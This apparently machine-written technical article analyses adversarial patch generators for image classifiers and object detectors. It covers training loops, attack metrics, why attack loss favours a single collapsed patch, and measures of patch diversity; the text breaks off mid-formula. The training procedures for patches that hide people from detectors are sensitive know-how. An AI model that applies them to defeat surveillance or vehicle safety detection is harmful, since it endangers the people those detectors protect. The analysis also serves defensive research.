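# Attack strength, naturalness and diversity in generated adversarial patches

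## What a patch generator does and what is asked of it

An adversarial patch is a bounded image region, such as a printed sticker or a T-shirt design, that makes a vision model give a wrong output when it appears in the scene. The model under attack, called the victim model, is usually an image classifier, which assigns one label to a whole picture, or an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels each box. Researchers first made patches one at a time. A patch generator is a model that can produce many patches, each from a latent vector (a list of numbers, usually random at first), a seed image or a text prompt. Its builders generally want patches that defeat the victim model, look like ordinary images and differ from one another. Training a generator only to defeat the victim model does not encourage the other two properties.

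### Patches and faint perturbations

Adversarial examples for image models began as changes too faint for a person to see. The attacker takes one picture and looks for the change that maximises the probability of a chosen wrong label without altering any pixel by more than a small amount. The change covers the whole picture and is made for that picture alone, and the attacker has to alter the picture itself.

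Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up invisibility. They replaced one region of the picture outright and left the rest alone. Inside the region any pixel can take any value, and in return the same patch has to work on pictures that the attacker has never seen. Their objective was

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the attacker's chosen label, and A pastes the patch p onto the image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. In their best-known demonstration the classifier VGG16, a network from 2014, labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With a small sticker beside the banana, the output became "toaster" with 99% confidence. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, did far worse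 than the patch, so depicting a toaster does not explain the effect. Brown and colleagues suspected that a classifier which must give one label per picture learns to pick the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. They did not test that idea separately.

Their victim models are now old. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested ten published patches on ten classifiers. Other researchers had optimised the patches against three early networks. VGG16's accuracy fell from 78.30% to 46.45%, while that of ViT-B/16, a transformer, fell only from 85.10% to 82.68%. But this tests how well old patches transfer, not what a patch designed for transformers can do. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, report success above 99% on ViT-B/16 for patches from their own generator, positioned using a heat map.

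### One training step

An object detector outputs locations as well as labels. YOLOv2, a widely used detector from 2017, does this in a single pass. It divides the image into a grid and returns five candidate boxes for each cell, each with a position, a size, an "objectness" score (the probability that the box holds any object) and a score for every class. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this division between single-pass and two-stage detectors to sort the field. In both designs, a filter then removes low-confidence boxes and near-duplicates. A patch that pushes the scores on a person below the confidence cut-off therefore removes that person from the output.

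*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) attacks the detector YOLOv2 with a square patch of about 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people differ in clothes, pose and size. In each training step, the detector first runs on ordinary photographs and returns a box for every person it finds. The software then takes the current patch, which starts as random pixels, rotates it randomly by up to 20 degrees, randomly rescales it, adds noise, and shifts its brightness and contrast. It pastes the patch at a fixed position relative to each box and passes the altered photographs to the detector. The attack loss is the highest objectness score that remains. Backpropagation computes how a small change to each pixel of the patch would change the loss, which is possible because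 every operation between the patch and the score is differentiable. An optimiser then changes the pixels to lower the loss, while the detector's weights stay fixed. Two smaller loss terms favour smooth colour transitions and printable colours.

Without the random transformations, the patch could come to depend on one exact size, angle and lighting, which no camera will reproduce. Averaging over many altered versions leaves only the patterns that survive the alterations. Brown and colleagues' formula averages over transformations for the same reason.

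Using a generator does not change the middle of this loop. The patch is now G(z), the output of the generator G for the latent vector z, and the backward pass continues through the patch into the generator's weights or, if those are frozen, into z.

### Measuring the damage

The usual measure of attack strength against detectors is average precision (AP), the detector's accuracy for one class across confidence thresholds. The mean of AP over classes is mAP. A detector's box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the people present that the detector correctly boxes. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, write AP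 as a sum of gains in recall, each weighted by the precision at that point.

Take five photographs with two people in each. Without a patch the detector finds all ten people and draws no false boxes, so AP is 1. With the patch it returns only five boxes:

| Box, by falling confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.2 |
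| 3 | no | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.3 |

Recall rises at boxes 1, 2 and 4, so AP = 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.275. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of patched test cases in which the attack reaches its goal. Cao and colleagues compute it as one minus the share of people correctly detected, which here gives 1 − 3/10 = 70%. ASR depends on the confidence threshold. If the operator keeps only the two most confident boxes, it rises to 80% with the same patch. For this reason, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) average ASR over nine thresholds in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. They also count images rather than people.

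Both measures can overstate an attack's strength. Suppose the two false boxes in the example each cover only a third of a different person, too little to reach an IoU of 0.5. ASR counts those two people as hidden, but a car relying on this detector would still brake for them, and only five of the ten people are missing from the output. Cao and colleagues propose a stricter rate, which counts an image as a success only if at least one person in it overlaps no box. If the five missing people appear in three of the five photographs, that rate is 60%.

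Thys and colleagues found that a patch of random noise lowered AP from 100% to 94.02%, while their best patch lowered it to 25.53%. The noise patch is a useful control because it shows that covering part of the body has little effect by itself. The score without a patch is 100% only because they used the detector's own boxes on the unpatched photographs as the correct answers. Choices like this make absolute values hard to compare between papers. Hu and colleagues tested the same patch, copied from the paper, on the same detector and test photographs and measured 35.2%.

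YOLOv2 is long out of date, but other detectors share its weakness. Zheng and colleagues ran 13 attacks across 11 detectors. Without defenses, AP for people averaged 30.74%, ranging from 4.56% on the most vulnerable detector to 65.14% on YOLOv7, the most resistant. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports extremely low mAP when patches are tested on the same detector used to train them.

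ASR needs more care than AP because the attack's goal varies between papers. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) scores a hiding attack by how often the object disappears. For an altering attack, it also requires the detector to report the attacker's chosen class in the object's place, which is harder. For classifiers, success can mean any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Kazoom and colleagues define ASR in the main text as the share of patched images that receive the target label, and in the appendix as the share that receive any incorrect label. One of their classifiers was right on 77.90% of clean images, so a patch with no effect would score about 22% under the appendix definition. Their smallest patch scores 19.32% on ResNet-50, which misclassifies about 25% of clean images, so the figures are unlikely to all follow that definition.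 *AdvScene* (2026) reports the raw rate alongside an "attack gain" that excludes failures that would have happened without the patch.

### Three designs for a generator

Most patch generators draw on one of two kinds of image model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns latent vectors into images, and the discriminator receives real and generated images and estimates which are real. Training continues until the generated images resemble the real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the competition between the networks, not to an attack on a victim model. The second kind is the diffusion model, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) defines as a model that learns to reverse a process that gradually corrupts data with noise. It makes a new image by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

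The simplest design trains a generator from scratch on the attack loss, without a discriminator or a collection of real images to imitate. Hu and colleagues used this design in 2022 to make textures for clothing. Their network turned random latent vectors into patterns that lowered the detector's confidence, and they added a second loss term to make different latent vectors produce different patches. Kazoom and colleagues call their generator a conditional GAN, but it also belongs in this group because its loss has no discriminator term. It combines the attack loss with two consistency losses, which penalize differences from a seed image, one in pixels and the other in the features that a fixed network extracts.

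A second design trains the generator together with a discriminator, so that looking real and defeating the victim model are goals of the same training run. For PS-GAN, a method from 2019, Kazoom and colleagues give the objective as

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] + λL

Here D is the discriminator's estimate that an image is real, x is a real image and L is the attack loss. The discriminator's training raises this quantity and the generator's training lowers it. The weight λ sets the trade-off between realism and attack strength.

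The third design uses a generator already trained on ordinary images, leaves it unchanged and searches for an input that produces an effective patch. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) summarises the best-known case, a 2021 method by Yu-Chih-Tuan Hu and colleagues, as P = G(z), where only z changes. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) also searches for z, but without gradients. It uses an evolution strategy that samples many latent vectors and moves towards the better ones. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model. This design is appealing because the output should resemble the images the generator learned to make, whichever z the search selects, although the strongest patch may not resemble them.

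Optimising pixels directly, as Thys and colleagues did, has no such restriction, but it uses no generator and each run produces only one patch. Training a generator takes more computation at the start, after which it can produce a new patch from each latent vector with almost no further computation. The pretrained design resembles a generator but, like pixel optimisation, needs a new search for each patch.

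Directly optimised patches have tended to be stronger than generated ones, though the margin varies. On YOLOv2, Hu and colleagues measured an AP of 0.470 for random samples from their trained generator and 0.362 after they searched for its best latent pattern, against 0.352 for the directly optimised patch of Thys and colleagues. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner, 2022) compared direct optimisation with the two GAN-based designs on the 2018 detector YOLOv3. AP for people was 80.3% without a patch and 55.2% with a plain black square. Joint training with a discriminator reduced it to 46.0%, pretrained generators to between 32.0% and 41.8%, and pixel optimisation to 28.4%. With only 45 test images, the smaller differences mean little, but the gap between the pixel-optimised patch and the jointly trained one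 is wide.

### Three goals that can come apart

Attack strength is how much a patch degrades the victim model's output, measured by AP, ASR or a similar metric. Naturalness is how much the patch looks like an ordinary image or design, according to people or a score meant to approximate their judgment. A single patch can be both strong and natural, but diversity applies only to a set of patches. It is how much they differ from one another, by a stated measure. Stealth, which writers often conflate with naturalness, is how likely a patch is to go unnoticed in its setting by people or patch-detecting software. A natural-looking patch can still be conspicuous, as a daisy would be on a stop sign.

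A set of a hundred patches can meet any two of the three goals and fail the third. A hundred photographs of different flowers are natural and diverse, but they are probably close to useless as patches, as the real toaster was. A hundred runs of pixel optimisation, with different random starts and loss terms, could produce strong patches with visibly different patterns, but none would pass for an ordinary picture. A generator might also map every latent vector to the same convincing daisy, which hides people very well. That set would be strong and natural but not diverse. This is called collapse, and the attack loss does not prevent it, because a hundred copies of one excellent patch score as well as a hundred different patches of equal strength.

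Whether collapse matters depends on what the patches are for. One patch is enough to hide from one camera once, but a defender training a model to withstand or detect patches needs many, because a model trained on a single pattern may learn little beyond that pattern. Kumar and Agarwal describe a 2020 defence that used a GAN to supply training patches for this purpose. Zheng and colleagues assembled 94 types of patch, and training on them improved existing defences by an average of 15.09% in AP at an IoU of 0.5. Those patches came from 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, so the result leaves open whether one generator could supply as much variety.

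An attacker, by contrast, has to worry that a defender will learn to detect a patch. Kumar and Agarwal trained simple classifiers on VGG16 features to tell patched images from clean ones, then tested them on new images with the same patch. Accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00 for each of the ten patches. An attacker with only one design may therefore be unable to use it once a defender has a copy, and a collapsed generator can't produce a different one.

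## Theory: why training for attack success alone favours a single patch

The training loss of a patch generator is an average over the patches it produces. Write ℓ(P) for the attack loss of one patch P, already averaged over photographs, positions and transformations, and q(P) for the probability that a random latent vector leads the generator to P. Training lowers

L(q) = Σ q(P) ℓ(P)

where an integral replaces the sum if patches vary continuously. This expression is linear in q. If one generator has a loss of 0.30 and another 0.50, tossing a coin between them for each patch gives exactly 0.40, whether or not their patches look alike. No weighted average can fall below its smallest member, so L(q) is at least ℓ(P*), the loss of the strongest patch P* that the generator can make. A generator that outputs P* for every latent vector reaches this minimum.

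The closest published version of the argument concerns faint perturbations. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) wanted to train a classifier on many different perturbations of each image, so they looked for the distribution of perturbations with the highest expected classification loss. That expected loss can't exceed the loss from the single worst perturbation, and they concluded that the best distribution "will degenerate into a Dirac one", which puts all its probability on a single point. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the inequality shows that a single point is enough to reach the optimum, but other distributions may reach it too.

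### Ties, adaptive generators and unfinished training

If two patches tie for the lowest attack loss, producing them in any proportion gives the same average loss. The loss therefore penalises variety only when it introduces weaker patches.

Near ties between patches may be common, even if exact ties are unlikely. Dong and colleagues compared samples from a distribution trained with a reward for spread with repeated runs of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard search that follows the gradient in small steps from a random start. On an undefended classifier, the samples lay 1.95 apart on average, against 1.56 for the PGD runs. Both attacks cut that classifier's accuracy to 0.00%, so any difference in strength could not be measured. On a classifier hardened against PGD, accuracy was 49.97% under the distribution and 50.03% under PGD, so the extra spread did not visibly weaken the attack.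 These tests used tiny pictures and Wide ResNets, a 2016 classifier design, and each distribution was trained for a single picture. A patch that has to work on every photograph may have fewer equally good alternatives.

A generator that takes the photograph as input can also lower its average loss by varying the patch from one photograph to another, since the strongest patch for a cyclist may differ from the strongest patch for someone in a long coat. For any one photograph, though, the original argument still applies, and the generator can ignore its latent vector without raising the loss.

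The argument also assumes a fixed victim model. If a defender kept retraining the detector on the generator's output, ℓ would depend on q, and if the generator produced only one patch, that patch would soon weaken. Ordinary training freezes the detector's weights, so a single patch does not lose strength in this way.

Finally, linearity describes the optimum, and gradient descent may stop somewhere else. A new generator with random weights gives different outputs for different latent vectors, and these could settle into separate local minima. Working against this, all latent vectors share one set of weights. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, analysed how far the effect of one training step can spread. Suppose a step moves the output for one latent vector a distance ε closer to some image. The step also moves the outputs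 for neighbouring latent vectors towards that image, and this neighbourhood can extend to a radius of

r = ε / (4s)

where s is roughly the smallest ratio, over other latent vectors, of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their latent vectors. When the generator already turns distant latent vectors into similar images, s is small and r is large. Collapse can therefore reinforce itself, since the flatter the generator becomes, the more latent vectors each step can carry along.

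### An entropy term

Hu and colleagues, whose 2022 generator for clothing textures has no discriminator, avoid the problem on paper by changing the target. They define a distribution over patches in which stronger patches are more probable:

p(P) = exp(−U(P)) / Z

U measures attack failure. It combines the detector's confidence on patched photographs with a smaller penalty for rough textures. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The generator's distribution q should then match p as closely as possible. For the mismatch they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the patches that the generator produces, which is zero only when q and p are the same. Substituting the formula for p gives

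KL(q‖p) = E[log q(P)] − E[log p(P)] = E[U(P)] − H(q) + log Z

Here H(q) = −E[log q(P)] is the entropy of q, which measures how widely q spreads its probability. For a finite list of patches, it is zero when q produces only one of them and largest when all are equally likely. Log Z does not depend on the generator, so minimising the divergence means minimising expected U minus H(q). Expected U is linear in q, like the attack loss, but entropy is not.

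Hu and colleagues divide the detector's confidence and the roughness penalty by a constant β when they compute U. Multiplying the whole objective by β shows that the generator minimises the expected score minus β times the entropy, so β is the weight on entropy. As β approaches zero, the generator is again trained on the attack loss alone.

Suppose a generator can make only three patches, A, B and C, which leave average detector scores of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60. With β = 0.1, the formula for p gives them weights of exp(−3.5) = 0.0302, exp(−4) = 0.0183 and exp(−6) = 0.0025. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.0510, gives the shares in the second row below. The last column is the exponential of the entropy, the number of equally common patches that would have the same entropy.

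| Loss | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean detector score | Effective patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack loss alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Attack loss with entropy | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| Attack loss with naturalness penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Attack loss with both | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 2.5 |

Entropy raises the effective number of patches from 1 to 2.3 and the mean detector score from 0.35 to 0.38. How favourable this trade-off is depends on β, which has to be comparable to the differences between the scores. At β = 0.01, A keeps 99% of the probability. At β = 1, the shares are 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29, so attack strength has little effect on them.

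The entropy term also protects common patches much more than rare ones. With β = 0.1, the objective (mean score minus 0.1 times entropy) is 0.298 at the optimum, 0.350 for a generator that makes only A, and 0.303 for one that makes A and B in the best proportions but never makes C. Losing C raises the objective by only 0.005, a difference that noise in training could easily hide.

For the third row, suppose that A is garish, B is passable and C looks like an ordinary print, and that a naturalness loss adds penalties of 0.30, 0.10 and 0. The totals are 0.65, 0.50 and 0.60. B has the lowest total, so all the probability moves to it, and the output is still a single patch, although it looks better than before.

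### From entropy to mutual information

The entropy of a real generator is hard to compute, because the network produces patches without reporting how probable each one is. Hu and colleagues get around this with the identity

I(P; z) = H(P) − H(P | z)

I(P; z) is the mutual information between the patch and the latent vector, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. H(P | z) is the uncertainty about the patch that remains once the latent vector is known. Their generator is deterministic, so the latent vector fixes the patch. They treat H(P | z) as a constant, drop it and maximise mutual information instead of entropy.

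This is correct for a finite list of patches, because H(P | z) is zero and the mutual information therefore equals the entropy. It fails for continuous values, where the dropped constant is infinite, as Hu and colleagues concede in a footnote. The constant should be minus infinity, as *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) explains, and subtracting it from a finite entropy makes the mutual information infinite. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) proves the same result using the delta function, which Hu and colleagues also use to express that z determines the patch.

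The entropy is also a problem, because the generator's distribution has no density in the space of possible patches. Their latent vector has 128 × 9 × 9 = 10,368 numbers, while their patch has 3 × 324 × 324 = 314,928, so the patches the generator can produce form a surface with no volume in that space. The KL divergence that the derivation sets out to minimise is therefore infinite whatever the weights. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) notes the same absence of a continuous distribution in network layers wider than the input.

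Infinite mutual information does not guarantee plenty of variety. Suppose a generator always outputs patch A plus a trace of the latent vector, far too weak for an eye or a printer to resolve. A lemma in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) shows that mutual information is infinite when a continuous output depends continuously on a continuous input over some region, however weakly. The generator's mutual information is therefore infinite at every trace strength above zero, and falls to zero only when the trace disappears. Yang and colleagues define a mode as a set of images whose differences people cannot perceive, so this generator has collapsed completely by their definition.

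Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the mutual information is finite in practice, but the problem remains. *GILBO* (2018), which measures mutual information in image generators, also points out that the value can be finite when a map merges many inputs: an output that records only the sign of z carries one bit. For a 32-bit number between −1 and 1, it gives a maximum of 26 bits. At that rate, 10,368 latent numbers could carry about 270,000 bits, whereas picking one of a thousand visibly different patches takes about ten. A generator therefore has ample room to encode its latent vector in invisible differences.

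Hu and colleagues do not train on mutual information itself. They use an estimator from earlier work called Deep InfoMax, in which an auxiliary network T receives a patch and a latent vector. T learns to return a high number if the patch came from that vector and a low number if the vector belongs to another patch. The estimator is

J = E[−log(1 + exp(−T))] − E[log(1 + exp(T))]

where the first average runs over matched pairs and the second over mismatched ones. Neither part can be positive, so J cannot exceed zero. If every latent vector gives the same patch, T has nothing to go on, its best answer is 0 for every pair, and J is −2 log 2, or about −1.39. The whole reward for moving from total collapse to perfect matching is thus 1.39.

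For a generator with k equally common patches and an ideal T, the formula reduces to J = −log(1 + 1/k) − log(1 + k)/k, and J levels off while entropy keeps rising:

| Equally common patches | Entropy | J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.95 |
| 10 | 2.30 | −0.34 |
| 100 | 4.61 | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −0.01 |

Going from 100 patches to 1,000 raises the entropy by 2.30 but J by only 0.05. Hu and colleagues' theorem is that minimising the KL divergence is equivalent to minimising expected U minus J, but this is false even for a finite list of patches where the earlier steps hold. J is better understood as a penalty on severe collapse, and it has little further effect once T can match most pairs.

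T also receives the patch directly, before the software adds noise and pastes it onto a photograph, so a faint code could be enough to bring J close to zero. Training might still produce visible variety first, because T is a network that starts untrained and can probably learn to use a difference in colour or layout sooner than a faint code. The derivation doesn't guarantee this, and only measurements on trained generators can show whether it happens.

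Dong and colleagues use a similar approach in the generator-based version of their method. A second network tries to reconstruct the latent vector from the perturbation, and the generator receives a reward when the reconstruction is accurate. This reward keeps growing as the reconstruction becomes more precise, so it does not level off in the same way. But invisible differences between perturbations can make the reconstruction precise as easily as visible ones can.

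Adding noise before measuring mutual information partly fixes the problem. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) describes how noise turns each output into a small cloud, and mutual information falls as the clouds overlap. The measure then depends on the distance between outputs, and the noise level roughly sets how large a difference must be to count. But small differences can still add up. A hidden signal with a tenth of the noise's standard deviation carries only about 0.007 bits in one pixel value, but about 72 bits across 10,000 independent values.

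The estimate also depends on the noise level, or on the bin size if the analyst bins the values. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating mutual information for deterministic networks "problematic, if not futile", and shows that bins wider than the gaps between clusters push the estimate towards zero. A high estimate of mutual information between latent vectors and patches therefore does not show that the patches look different.

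### Losses on single patches and on the whole set

In the three-patch example, the naturalness penalty changed which patch was optimal, but the optimum was still a single patch. The same holds for any loss that scores patches one at a time and averages the scores. ℓ(P) can include terms for smoothness, printable colours, resemblance to a flower and a low score from a fixed patch detector, but the total remains linear in q, so putting all the probability on one patch is still optimal. Adding such terms may even make collapse more likely if they break ties between patches with equal attack loss.

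Consistency losses are a partial exception because they can give the generator several targets. A class-consistency loss keeps the patch recognisable as a given class. If the training procedure assigns the class, say "dog" for one patch and "umbrella" for the next, each class has its own best patch, so ten classes can yield as few as ten different patches. If the loss has a very low weight, the same patch might be best for several classes. If the patch can resemble any class, there is again a single best patch overall.

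A seed-consistency loss ties each patch to a seed image, so the output inherits variety from the seeds, usually in reduced form. Suppose the attack loss near the strongest patch P* grows as a‖P − P*‖², and the consistency loss is b‖P − S‖² for a seed S. The best patch is then the weighted average

P = (aP* + bS) / (a + b)

The difference between two patches is b/(a + b) times the difference between their seeds. Half of the seed difference remains when the weights are equal, and a tenth remains when the attack term is nine times as strong. Real attack losses have many local minima and won't follow this formula closely, but it shows how seed consistency can keep patches technically distinct while they converge on one design.

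Kazoom and colleagues credit their seed-consistency loss with "preventing mode collapse". Their generator takes a seed patch and no latent vector, so it can produce only one patch per seed. Their loss formula averages over seeds, but their published training procedure lists a single seed patch as its input. With many seeds, the loss should preserve some of the differences between them, as the weighted average suggests, but it cannot create variety that the seeds lack. The claim may hold for varied seeds, but their experiment removing each loss term in turn does not test it, because they reported attack success and no measure of how much the patches differ.

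To change the number of patches, a loss has to depend on the set. Entropy does, because the contribution of each patch depends on how common it is. A pairwise-distance term does too, because it compares the outputs for two latent vectors. Yang and colleagues reward the generator for increasing

E[ min( ‖G(z₁) − G(z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖, τ ) ]

where the cap τ stops the reward from growing without limit. The ratio inside is the one that governs how far a training step can spread, so keeping it high also limits the number of latent vectors that one step carries along. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, use a related term for faint perturbations, with distances in the victim classifier's features.

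Rewarding pairwise distance gives a different optimum from rewarding entropy. Suppose A, B and C are all one unit apart, and the loss subtracts 0.1 times the average distance between two randomly drawn patches. The best shares are then 62.5% for A, 37.5% for B and zero for C. Entropy never reduces a share to zero, because adding a small enough share of a missing patch brings an arbitrarily large gain relative to that share. With pairwise distance the gain is finite, so a weak enough patch gets no share. Average distance can also be high when there are very few distinct patches. If patches lie along a line of length 1, spreading them evenly gives an average distance of one third, while putting half at each end gives one half.

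### Why a discriminator can still fail

A discriminator scores one image at a time, like a naturalness penalty, but it also keeps learning from the generator's output. If the generator makes only one daisy, that daisy appears far more often among generated images than among real ones. An ideal discriminator then learns to mark it as generated, which raises the generator's loss and pushes it towards other images. For any image x, the ideal discriminator returns

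D(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + q(x))

where r(x) is how common the image is in the real collection and q(x) how common it is in the generator's output. Because q appears in the score, the loss depends on the whole set. The real collection also limits what the discriminator can encourage: if it contains only daisies, so at best will the output.

Actual discriminators fall short of this ideal. Between updates, the discriminator is fixed and the generator maximises an average of single-image scores, so one image is best until the next update. If the discriminator learns to reject the daisy, the generator can switch to a rose and later switch back, without ever producing both. Mao, Lee and colleagues (2019) also note in *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* that earlier work attributes missing kinds of image to the lack of a penalty for omitting them. All kinds tend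 to receive similar scores, so gradient descent favours the larger ones.

The problem is worse when the generator also receives an input picture or a label. Yang and colleagues observe that the training data usually contain only one correct output for each input, so the generator sees no examples of other valid outputs. Mao and colleagues tested Pix2Pix, a generator that translates one kind of picture into another, on building façades. They measured diversity with LPIPS, the average distance between images in a trained network's features, where zero means no difference. Pix2Pix scored 0.0003 despite its discriminator, and adding a pairwise-distance term raised the score to 0.1894. The images also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety did not reduce realism.

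Yang and colleagues also found that the baseline was nearly deterministic on a similar task, with a diversity score of 0.01. A weight of 8 on their distance term raised diversity to 0.18 and lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, from 85 to 57. A weight of 20 raised diversity only to 0.20 but increased FID to 191, so the added differences were evidently no longer realistic.

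These GANs date from before 2020, and none was trained to fool a victim model. An attack loss constantly pushes the generator towards the strongest patch, which makes the discriminator's task harder. One known remedy, minibatch discrimination, lets the discriminator evaluate a whole batch at once, so it can detect copies even if each image would pass alone.

### Three faults that share a name

Writers use "collapse" for at least three faults. In the strict sense, it means that the generator ignores its latent vector. The linearity argument explains why the attack loss permits this, and the natural check is to compare the outputs for many latent vectors. A loss on the whole set of outputs can counter this kind of collapse if it responds to differences people can see.

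Separate searches can also end in similar patches. Mopuri and colleagues report that earlier methods for finding one faint perturbation effective on most images gave very similar results when the starting point or the order of the training data changed. The PGD runs that Dong and colleagues compared with their learned distribution show a milder version of this. The shape of the loss is a more likely cause than linearity, since a single wide valley will draw in searches from many starting points. Linearity does not explain the similarity because each search returns one patch and has no distribution to concentrate. Searches can produce similar patches even with a pretrained generator whose random samples are highly varied, if every search over its latent vectors leads to the same region. In that case, penalising each new search for approaching patches already found would be a better remedy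 than changing the generator's training loss, which would not address the cause.

A patch can also degenerate into a blank area or noise, like the patches that turn black in some searches with pretrained generators. This fault is visible in a single patch, and a set of degenerate patches may be very diverse. Kazoom and colleagues' remark about mode collapse also mentions "degenerate adversarial patterns", and seed consistency plausibly does help prevent these, because it penalises any patch that strays far from an ordinary image. A diversity term doesn't prevent them and could make the fault worse, since two patterns of random noise differ greatly pixel by pixel.

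## How the diversity of a set of patches is measured

Diversity can be measured by comparing features of the patches such as their pixels, the representations a trained network extracts from them or the labels a classifier assigns them. How varied a set looks depends on which of these is compared. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 measures used mainly on text and found that they can give substantially different scores to the same data. The researchers divide diversity into three components, which apply equally well to patches. Variety is the number of distinct designs, balance is how evenly the patches are spread across those designs, and disparity is how much the designs differ.

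### Pixels and local structure

The simplest measure is the average difference between pixels. For two patches P and Q with N pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

d(P, Q) = (1/N) Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

and the diversity of a set is the average of d over all pairs. Now take a black-and-white checkerboard and shift it by one square. Every pixel flips, so the distance is 1, the largest possible value, although a person would call it the same design. Raising the contrast of every patch also increases the score without adding any designs.

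Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows at matching positions in the two patches:

SSIM = (2μₚμ_q + c₁)(2σₚ_q + c₂) / ((μₚ² + μ_q² + c₁)(σₚ² + σ_q² + c₂))

Here μ is the mean brightness in a window, σₚ² and σ_q² are the variances, σₚ_q is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for a pair is the average over windows. It is 1 for identical patches, so 1 − SSIM can serve as a distance. SSIM also fails on the checkerboard, because after the shift the covariance is the negative of the variance and SSIM is close to −1. Two unrelated patches of random noise score about 0, so by this measure they are more alike than the checkerboard and its shifted copy.

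### Features of a trained network

LPIPS compares network features, which respond to edges, textures and larger shapes, instead of pixels:

LPIPS(P, Q) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σᵢ ‖aₗ ⊙ (fₗᵢ(P) − fₗᵢ(Q))‖²

where fₗᵢ is the normalised feature vector at position i in layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions, and the weights aₗ multiply each feature according to how much it matters to human judgments of similarity. Small shifts usually matter less than they do in pixels.

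A higher LPIPS can come from worse images. Yang and colleagues lengthened the latent vector of BicycleGAN, an image-translation model, from 8 numbers to 256. LPIPS rose from 0.15 to 0.17, but FID, which measures distance from real images, rose from 62.95 to 111.45. Adversarial patches are also optimised to disturb the features of one vision network, while LPIPS relies on the features of another. If the two networks share weaknesses, a difference that no person would notice could produce a large LPIPS.

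### Image distance relative to latent distance

The ratio of image distance to latent distance, which both Mao et al. and Yang et al. reward in training, can also measure diversity. It directly tests whether the generator responds to its latent vector, since it is zero for every pair of latent vectors after complete collapse. But its size depends on the arbitrary scale of the latent vectors. If an engineer halves all the latent vectors and doubles the weights that receive them, the ratio doubles while every patch stays the same. The ratio also can't be used to compare a generator with pixel optimisation, which has no latent vector.

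Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Normalized Diversification*, describe two more failures. Scaling up the outputs increases their distances without curing collapse, and a generator whose outputs vary strongly in only one direction can appear highly diverse. A patch generator of the second kind might make one daisy in every shade from dark to bright. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each distance by the sum of distances from the same point:

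Dᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Liu and colleagues divide each pairwise distance by a sum of distances, for both latent vectors and outputs, and penalise pairs whose share of the distance is smaller in the outputs. Scaling all the output distances equally therefore doesn't change the penalty. However, the penalty is unreliable as a measure of diversity. If a collapsed generator adds an invisible trace of the latent vector to its one patch, the normalised distances can match perfectly, which makes the penalty zero. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in training by treating the divisor as a constant, which still pushes the outputs apart.

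### The effective number of patches

Average distance also differs little between sets that contain many distinct designs. Suppose 100 patches are split evenly into groups of identical copies, and patches in different groups are a distance of 1 apart. Going from 10 groups to 20 doubles the number of designs but raises the average distance only from 0.91 to 0.96. In tests by Su and colleagues, several alternatives outperformed mean pairwise distance on variety, balance and disparity. Half of their benchmark uses text and the other half uses simulated clusters of points, so the ranking may not apply to patches.

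Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow the idea of an effective number of species from ecology. The user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical patches, and enters the similarity of every pair in an n × n matrix K. The score is

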